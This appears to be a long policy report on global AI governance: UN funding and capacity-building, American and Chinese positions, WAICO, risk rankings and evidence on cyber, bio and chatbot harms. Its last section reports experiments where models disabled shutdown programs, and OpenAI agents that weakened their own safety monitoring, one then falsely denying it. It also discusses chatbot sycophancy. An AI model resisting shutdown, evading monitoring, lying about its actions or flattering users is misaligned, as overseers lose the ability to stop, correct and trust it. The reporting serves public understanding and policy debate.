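The study by Yong and colleagues also gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay. None of the attacks required anyone who spoke Zulu. A criminal in Oslo who wants help with a cyberattack can also use a translation program, so weak safeguards in Zulu put Norway at risk as well as South Africa.

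### What the UN has offered so far

The General Assembly's main text on the subject is resolution 78/311, which it adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024, just over three months after its first resolution on AI. China drafted it, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. It urges richer countries to help poorer ones through training, technical assistance, joint research and the transfer of technology on terms that both sides accept, but it provides no money for this. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which China could cite to oppose American limits on chip exports.

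The UN has since started a network of national centres, the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Saudi Arabia and Kenya called for it during the General Assembly, and by the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. They included Brazil, China, India, Rwanda, Senegal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Slovakia, the only EU member. In July, Guterres put the total at more than 20 and said the network would share knowledge and widen access to training. The network has no duty to test anything itself, though it might help an official in Kigali find a colleague in Brasília who has already tested a similar product.

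The money is supposed to come from a Global Fund for AI. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked Guterres for ways to finance capacity-building through voluntary contributions. In New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion and urged technology companies to contribute. In July he promised that he would "shortly" send the General Assembly his recommendations for a fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. In late November allAfrica still described the fund as a proposal, and his successor will have to raise most of the money.

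Three billion dollars would be about 0.6% of the nearly half a trillion that, according to Guterres, private investors put into AI infrastructure in 2025. Divided equally among 118 countries, it would give each about $25 million. That could pay a small team of testers for several years, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a large data centre.

The shared pools of graphics processors that participants proposed in Bridgetown are at an earlier stage. Xinhua reports that governments, businesses and philanthropies would fund them jointly, but there is no public figure for their size or cost, and no list of host countries. Developing countries also have offers from outside the UN, including a new organisation that China launched in July. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that it launched with 29 signatories.

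### Whether the money buys safety or only more AI

A sceptic would say that most of this money will help countries use AI, and that it is called safety funding to attract attention. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of discussions among diplomats and experts, gives this view some support. It records a strong emphasis on finance, skills, data and computing power, all of which could support testing but would be just as useful for selling AI.

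Companies also have an interest in the confusion between using AI and being able to check it. According to allAfrica, Microsoft president Brad Smith told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but also needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. A company that trains 10,000 civil servants to use its chatbot gains 10,000 likely customers. The country gains some useful skills, but if it still has nobody who can check AI, more people now rely on a product that has had no local check.

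A shared pool of processors helps a country test only *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own machines, so a country needs permission and a budget for access to test them. Open-weight models are easier to inspect, and the Scientific Panel notes that sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot withdraw the model. But anyone who downloads one can also remove its safeguards.

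A stronger state does not always make its people safer. Segun and colleagues report that police in Uganda said face-recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists worried about the government's human rights record. Better computers and better-trained officers would have made the system more effective, which is what the activists feared. This is probably why Segun and colleagues' five-point plan begins with protecting the rights of the people most vulnerable to harm from AI, ahead of an African AI Safety Institute. This risk is also a reason to keep a testing body independent of the ministries that buy and use the systems.

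Still, adoption and safety are harder to separate than the sceptic suggests. The Scientific Panel describes AI that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease. It saved patients' sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. In that case, spending on clinics and nurses was also spending on safety, since a correct diagnosis would not have helped patients without treatment.

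A donor that wants to pay for safety can insist on results that can only come from testing. The Global Fund, for example, could ask each country how many AI products its officials tested before buying, how many they rejected or sent back, and how many faults they reported to developers. Course attendance would be a poor measure of whether anyone is safer.

### Whether a small state needs its own testers

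Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its AI safety institute. That was about £1.50 per person, but the same sum would be about £350 per person in Barbados. Most small states cannot afford such an institute, and much of its work would be a waste of their money. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent in Britain can also do so in Barbados, so one good test can serve both countries.

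Pakistan's delegate, too, asked for shared tools, pooled expertise and cooperation across regions rather than a laboratory in every country. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Scientific Panel, told the United Nations session that countries do not need to build duplicate evaluation infrastructure. The network of safety institutes has already divided some tests by language among its members. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* cites the AI Safety Network of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, as an example of how smaller countries can pool resources.

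Shared review of medicines is an encouraging precedent for shared review of AI. For about a decade, the Caribbean Public Health Agency has reviewed medicines for small states that could not review them alone. It draws on approvals by larger regulators, and each government still decides whether to admit the product. But a shared AI reviewer would have to repeat its work much more often, because a company can change a chatbot overnight, while a tablet's ingredients stay the same from year to year.

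A pool may also get better access than its members could separately. Brookings' *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies* warns that Caribbean countries could become dependent on foreign systems that do not reflect their priorities. If Barbados alone makes testing a condition of sale, as Mottley wants to do with the right to switch a system off, a large company can give up that market with little loss. It would find that harder if fifteen governments made the same demand. The choice of host matters too, because a region that relies on one large neighbour's testers becomes dependent on that neighbour.

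Some of the checking has to be done within the country. Outsiders are unlikely to know how Barbadians describe chest pain in dialect, or which clinic has a working ambulance. Somebody in the health ministry also has to understand the pooled test report well enough to ask what it left out. Mottley said in Bridgetown that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. A small state might need three or four well-trained officials, some local doctors and teachers who can try out a product, and the legal power to refuse it.

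Pakistan's principle is too strong if it means that every nation must assess AI itself. People and most governments trust aircraft they could not inspect because someone competent, with no stake in selling the aircraft, has checked them and is accountable for mistakes. Few developing countries yet have such checks on the AI they buy. A regional tester could provide much of this checking for a fraction of what these countries would spend separately, provided that developers gave it access to their systems. Most of those developers are in the United States and China, and a tester in Bridgetown or Nairobi has little power to compel them.

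## The American and Chinese positions

Between them, the American and Chinese governments have authority over most developers of frontier AI systems. American officials reject global governance of AI, while Chinese officials want the UN at the centre of it. In practice their positions are closer, because neither government has offered to let an outside body inspect its companies and each wants other countries to use its technology.

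### The American case

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a Security Council debate in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The UN launched the Global Dialogue the next day, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* cites the debate as a sign that not every country supported the new forum. At a summit in New Delhi the following February, Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States then signed the summit's voluntary declaration, so it seems to object to international authority over AI more than to joint statements about it.

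One argument for this position is that people benefit from AI only when they use it. If software can find cancers earlier, delaying it for a year to negotiate rules also leads to deaths. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, the United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke mostly about adoption and economic growth. Richardson (2026), who attended, reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that Strickland said companies often understand the scope of AI development better than governments do, so countries should involve industry in shaping standards. Companies do know more about their models, but they also have a reason to prefer lenient standards.

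American officials also distrust some of the governments that would help run an international body. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that such bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for face recognition and surveillance. The State Department said it would argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Kratsios also objected on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that voters cannot remove a UN committee as they can a government that regulates AI badly.

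President Trump does see some role for the UN. In his speech to the General Assembly in September 2025, he said that AI could be dangerous as well as great, and proposed an AI system to verify that countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. NBC News reported that he hoped the UN could play a "constructive role". The proposal is a change from 2001, when the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the same convention.

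Kratsios's objection is stronger against some proposals than others. The framework Guterres wants is not a treaty, and the Global Dialogue cannot give orders, so neither amounts to centralised control. But the leaders who signed the Norwegian and Finnish call want to explore creating an institution that sets standards and enables verification, and an inspectorate like the nuclear agency would need powers over American companies.

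### Executive Order 14409

The administration does accept that frontier systems can threaten national security. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets out how the federal government may see such systems before the public does. According to Tanner and colleagues, officials use a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", and the developer of a covered model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences, permits and advance approval, so a developer that declines can still release its model.

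The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency lead this work. The standards institute that houses CAISI has only a consultative role. The Treasury will also run a clearinghouse where companies and the operators of services such as power grids can coordinate to find and fix software flaws.

It is unclear what officials are supposed to do with their 30 days. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece published by a Geneva security policy centre, treats the order as a template for testing models before release. Tanner and colleagues read it more narrowly, pointing out that it does not directly mention testing and that the only evaluative purpose it gives for the access is identifying covered models. They also could not tell whether this access would connect to CAISI's existing agreements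 with developers. The agencies may well use the access to test models, but the order does not guarantee that they will.

Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Its four headings are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer might regard such a limit as a safeguard, for example if it thinks its model is too unreliable to help choose military targets, but it can lose its government contracts by insisting on the limit.

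### Why the country that sponsored resolution 78/265 changed its position

The United States had drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI only two years earlier. Its position changed mainly because of the November 2024 election. An order by President Biden had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

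Trump's officials object to the resolution's subject, using AI for sustainable development, as well as to the forum that adopted it. In March 2025 an American delegate told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the Sustainable Development Goals. The present administration could hardly sponsor the resolution without rewriting much of it.

The two administrations also differ on how to lead. Biden's officials hoped to shape what other countries expected of AI by negotiating a text that nearly everyone could support, while Trump's officials expect to gain influence by selling technology abroad. The AI Action Plan proposed exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and warned that these countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals.

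However, Strickland's position in Geneva was partly consistent with the resolution, which warns that safety standards must not hinder digital transformation. The resolution also still stands, because a sponsor cannot withdraw a text after the Assembly has adopted it.

### Pax Silica

The State Department's main group of partners on AI is Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, rare earths and other things that AI depends on. Its founding declaration is not binding. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined around its second summit in June 2026: the EU and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and Kazakhstan. This brought the total to 24 signatories. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement at the summit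 in favour of AI for economic growth.

Pax Silica members can also work through the UN. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and a Costa Rican co-chaired its session on safe AI. The EU joined Pax Silica and kept its AI Act, although the United States, which leads the partnership, regularly criticises European regulation.

Pax Silica deals more with supply than with how AI systems behave, but one of its projects might be useful for safety. The State Department plans a digital platform that would record where chips and critical minerals come from and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The department expects to sign three funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. It is designing the platform to help trade, but a reliable record of shipments would also be a good start for an international inspectorate, which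 would need to know where the chips are.

### Whether the American arrangements protect other countries

Suppose a new model can find flaws in payment software that banks use in fifty countries. NSA staff discover this during the 30 days before release, and the clearinghouse persuades the software's maker to fix the flaws. A bank in Barbados that installs the update is then safer, although its government has signed no agreement and paid nothing. Most users of American AI outside the United States could benefit in this way, because developers sell much the same models everywhere. This is the best argument for national arrangements, and it is especially strong for the United States, where so many frontier developers work.

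The protection is less dependable than the example suggests, because the developer has to volunteer and officials have to look for the right problem. Officials have little reason to look for problems that mainly affect foreigners, such as a mobile-money scam in Swahili. Because the process for designating models is classified, the Barbadian bank may not be able to find out whether anyone has examined the model.

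The NSA also has mixed motives, since it both defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones. It reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Somebody stole the NSA's tool and published it, and in May 2017 it was used in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and reached about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. If a frontier model discovers a similar flaw, the agency will again have to choose between reporting it so that it can be fixed and keeping it secret for its own use.

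Foreign buyers also depend on American decisions about supply. Cameron Kerry, who wrote the briefing with Tanner and colleagues, argued in a separate commentary in July 2026 that the administration had damaged its hopes of exporting American AI by embargoing Anthropic's latest models. Such an embargo may keep a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but it could also leave a foreign hospital without a product it relies on.

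The voluntary approach can therefore protect other countries when they share America's interests, as they often do on cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it gives them no right to see the results and no way to object when their interests differ. The administration could partly fix this without creating a licence or an international body, for instance by publishing a list of the models it has examined and sharing summaries of the results with other governments' testers.

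### The Chinese case

Chinese officials usually speak of "development and security" together. The second word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, as it does in the Chinese version of resolution 78/265. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), President Xi said when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China would balance development and security through laws, standards and ethical guidelines that keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

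The fullest statement of the Chinese position is the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which Xinhua published as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It calls AI an "international public good that benefits mankind". Most of its 13 points are about innovation, infrastructure, data, standards and help for poorer countries. One point deals with safety and calls for prompt risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, a system for testing AI, and ways to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. The plan does not specify who would run the tests or what would happen to a system that failed.

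The argument for the plan is that AI is unequally distributed, and that if a few rich countries write the rules and control the chips, they can hold everyone else back in the name of safety. Chinese officials conclude that every country should have access to the technology and be free to regulate it as it chooses, and that the UN should coordinate because all states belong to it. In Geneva, Ambassador Jia Guide called for the UN to be the "main channel". He defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026).

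Jia's definition is presumably meant to criticize American pressure on countries not to buy Chinese technology. China also objects to American limits on the sale of advanced chips. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argues that export controls reflect a zero-sum mindset and leave countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. Supporters of the controls would reply that the most advanced chips can also be used to train dangerous systems and equip an army.

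The Chinese position, like the American one, serves its own country's interests. China would benefit from an end to chip controls, and it can expect a sympathetic hearing at the UN, where developing countries are in the majority. But many of those countries have their own reasons for the same complaints about access, and the complaints are no weaker because China shares them. The emphasis on sovereignty is harder to defend on safety grounds, because it protects governments from foreign interference without protecting people whose own governments use AI to watch them.

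### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, in July 2025. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists all 37:

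| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
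| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore were not among them, and neither was any member of the EU. Nigeria and Egypt, two of Africa's largest economies, had not signed either. But not all of the organisation's members are opponents of the United States. Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica, and the leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the Norwegian and Finnish call to control frontier models. A Chinese research centre estimates that the members contain nearly half of the world's population, though China itself accounts for a large part of that.

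China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first founding member to approve it, out of 38 by then, and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

A Council of members will make decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The Council can create working groups and admit observers. SESEC gives the organisation's three priorities as building capacity, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI.

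A new organisation in Shanghai is hard to reconcile with the claim that the UN should be the main channel. China Economic Review describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. In response, Chinese officials can point to WAICO's third priority and to Guterres. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals. In the same speech, he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. UN News' *Guterres* reports that he also used the speech to ask governments for common approaches to testing, which is not among WAICO's three priorities.

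### China's safety rules at home

Chinese law is stricter than American federal law about what companies must do before releasing a chatbot. Under rules in force since August 2023, if a generative AI service offered to the public in China could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

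The assessment has a numerical pass mark, which resolution 78/265 lacks. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 published requirements for the assessment. Companies had to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. A model passed if it refused at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit is sensible because it stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

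The committee's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. It also covers discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers. A chatbot can therefore fail for discussing politics freely as well as for giving dangerous advice, and a foreign government told only that a chatbot passed does not know how much of the result concerns safety in the engineer's sense.

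Chinese experts are also paying more attention to frontier risks. According to GCSP, a TC260 framework has a special category for systems trained with about 10²⁶ calculations, and the Shanghai AI Lab has a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a successor to the World Internet Conference report, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend setting limits on dangerous capabilities in advance and keeping the option of shutting a system down. Contributors to the 2026 report came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and foreign universities, though the report states that it does not represent any country's position.

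The 2023 rules apply to services for the public in China, so they leave the same gap for foreigners as the American order does. If a company in Hangzhou publishes a model's weights and a clinic in Nairobi downloads them, the rules do not require anyone to have tested the model for use in Kenya.

### Whether WAICO has safety duties

WAICO could fill that gap if its members had to test the AI they export, report serious failures or warn one another about dangerous products. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the organisation aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC also mentions reducing risks, so safety is one of WAICO's purposes. But the published summaries describe no such duties, no inspectors and no penalties, and on this evidence WAICO is mainly a way to spread technology.

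That can still make people safer. Chinese officials in Geneva presented their country's cheap, open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Such models are easier for a country to inspect than closed ones. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, or seven or eight people a year from each country if divided among roughly 130. A small country could soon have a competent team if most of its trainees learned to test AI, but training them mainly to install Chinese products would increase its use of AI without improving its ability to check it.

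The organisation's work on standards may matter more than its training. A shared standard would let Kenya and Pakistan compare test results, but China is much stronger technically than most other members and could end up writing the standard for them. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. American officials also expect to gain influence through exports, so a small country has reason to put this question to both China and the United States.

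WAICO has barely begun, so it is too early for a firm verdict. The Council could set up a working group to test models in members' languages and publish the failures, including those of Chinese models. Its willingness to do so would be better evidence of WAICO's purpose than the wording of the agreement.

### The talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials also held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

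The talks under Trump have produced more announcements than published texts. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

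Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

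The missing text matters because the three descriptions would require different things. An army could keep a human "involved" by having an officer press a button every ten seconds to approve targets that an AI system has chosen. "Under human control" ought to mean that the officer has enough time and information to refuse a target. "Joint guardrails" could mean either of these or something else. Leaders sometimes agree privately on more than they publish, so Bessent may be right about what they said. But other governments cannot hold either country to a promise that only one side has described.

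### What the two governments agree on

GCSP argues that the major powers now recognise the same four extreme risks: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that act beyond their operators' control. The evidence is best for the first two, which governments can treat as ordinary national security questions, and weaker for the fourth. In his speech to the Security Council, Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. Qiao and colleagues take such risks more seriously but write that nobody yet understands their triggers well enough. They consider crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing.

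Both governments also have a way to examine AI before release. The American process is voluntary and aimed at national security, while the Chinese one is compulsory and partly political. Both insist on keeping their own rules, and neither was among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call. China is friendlier to the UN in principle, but it has not offered the UN any more power over its developers than the United States has.

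The incident channel may be the most useful thing the United States and China have announced, if it works. Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate. With a quick call, they could learn that it was an accident and help the company stop the agent. The two governments could do this without agreeing about the UN, export controls or the meaning of safety. As announced, the channel covers only these two countries, so neither would have to notify Barbados if the same agent broke into a bank there.

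## Which risks come first and how much evidence is enough to act

American and Chinese officials agree most readily about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A mother in Lima whose daughter's classmates made a sexual deepfake of the girl would probably have different priorities, as would a health minister who cannot check the software she buys. Ranking these risks requires knowing how likely and severe each is, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

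### Four lists of risks

The General Assembly listed the risks of AI in the preamble to resolution 78/265. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, covered a different set. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the Global Dialogue. Guterres has spoken about the subject all year.

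| Source | Risks included | Main emphasis | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 | Discrimination, loss of privacy, false information, wider gaps between countries, accidents, malicious use | Human rights and sustainable development | Military AI, loss of control, biological weapons |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Risks at the frontier | Bias, privacy, environmental damage, copyright; no chapter on military AI |
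| Scientific Panel | Most of the above, plus abuse imagery, harm from chatbots and environmental damage | AI's concentration in a few companies and countries, and weak methods of measuring it | Military AI |
| Guterres's speeches of 2026 | Harm to children, unsafe frontier systems, inequality, autonomous weapons | The urgency of shared rules | Estimates of how likely each risk is |

Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three categories. *Malicious use* is when somebody uses AI to do harm, such as writing a scam. A *malfunction* is a failure of the system itself, such as a wrong drug dose or an agent that ignores an instruction. *Systemic risks* come from widespread use, even if every system works as intended. For instance, if thousands of firms stop hiring trainees because AI does the work, there may be too few experienced staff ten years later, though no single firm caused the shortage.

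None of the four lists ranks the risks. The overlap between the two scientific reports is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the Panel that wrote the other, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf contributed to both, and the Panel cites the earlier report repeatedly. (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, have separately questioned whether the Panel has shown that it is independent.)

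However, 40 people from 37 countries had to agree on the Panel's text. At the UN briefing that launched it, co-chair Maria Ressa said this need for agreement had kept out the most alarming claims, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She may be right, but the need for agreement can also keep out reassuring claims that some members dispute.

### The line between civilian and military AI

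Military AI is missing from most of these texts because governments excluded it. The General Assembly limited resolution 78/265 to the non-military domain, and did the same for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325. The Panel reads this limit strictly, excluding both autonomous weapons and any misuse of chemistry and biology that involves armed forces, so its findings on such misuse are mainly about criminals and terrorists. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) points out that domestic surveillance was also largely missing from the Dialogue, although the mandate does not exclude it.

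The exclusion probably made agreement easier, since countries with advanced weapons programmes are unlikely to want 193 governments discussing them. But the same model can summarise patients' records for a hospital and intelligence reports for an army, and a test showing that it invents facts matters to both. Hardware can also have both civilian and military uses, and Guterres warned in Geneva about civilian chips reaching the battlefield, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

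Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group in Geneva had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold extra consultations in New York. Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

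Other military uses, such as software that recommends targets to an officer, are discussed in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and at a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, endorsed its declaration. The United States and China did not endorse it.

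The Security Council debated AI on 24 November 2026, the day after a Bridgetown summit that had kept military uses off its agenda. Unlike the Assembly and the summits, the Council can legally bind states, but each of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and all five are adding AI to their armed forces.

### Harms that already have victims

Among civilian risks, the evidence of harm is clearest for AI-generated sexual images of children. The Scientific Panel cites an estimate that people have turned photographs of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes. The estimate comes from surveys, and children may not know about an image or may not want to mention it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. Its total depends partly on how hard its analysts looked, so the true number is certainly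 higher. Governments do not need better statistics to decide whether this is a problem, though such statistics would help show which countermeasures work.

The harm that chatbots do to people in distress is harder to measure. According to the Scientific Panel, at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and studies have found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Multiplying these figures would not give the number of people injured, because most people who receive a bad answer come to no harm. Court cases describe particular deaths in detail but cannot show how common such deaths are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, but many of them may have been just as unwell before they used the chatbot.

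Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how long to talk instead of being assigned a time, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The Scientific Panel also reports studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to a person did.

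One cause of the harm is *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Agreement can be dangerous for a user who believes that his neighbours are spying on him.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Researchers can measure an AI system's hacking ability quite well, because a break-in either works or fails. In CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks, an agent tries to reproduce known flaws in real software. The Scientific Panel reports that the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. It also describes an Anthropic model, Mythos, that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security.

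The same ability helps defenders. The makers of the Firefox browser used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month, but with the help of advanced models they fixed 423 in April 2026. A clinic with old software and nobody to install updates gains little from these fixes, and attackers can study each published fix to find the flaws in the older version.

The Panel's figures are already out of date. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start. Real attacks would be harder, but no model had beaten even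 the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

Evidence about actual attacks is patchier. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations, but the evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses. A company can see what people do with its own models, but not what they do with a rival's models or with open-weight models on their own computers.

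Researchers cannot ethically test whether AI helps someone make a biological weapon, so they test parts of the process. *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Jasper Götting and colleagues, is an exam of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered 44% correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

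Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and an experiment with beginners gave a more reassuring result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five) completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind today's.

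Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The Scientific Panel considers the extent of this risk poorly understood. Both positions are reasonable, because a company that cannot rule out a catastrophe has reason to add a safeguard even if nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is.

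### Agents that disobey and models that recognise tests

The Scientific Panel states that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish describe a well-known experiment of this kind in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer and warned that the computer would shut down partway through. Some models disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish, even when the instructions told them to allow the shutdown. In the most extreme condition, one model did so in 97% of runs.

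The rate varied greatly with the wording and position of the instruction, which suggests that the models may have been weighing one instruction against another rather than trying to survive. But the reason matters little to an operator who needs to stop an agent that is deleting the wrong files.

Since then, similar behaviour has appeared outside laboratories. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* describes two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. The cases show that such failures happen in real use but not how often, because OpenAI has not published a comparable count of the tasks that went well.

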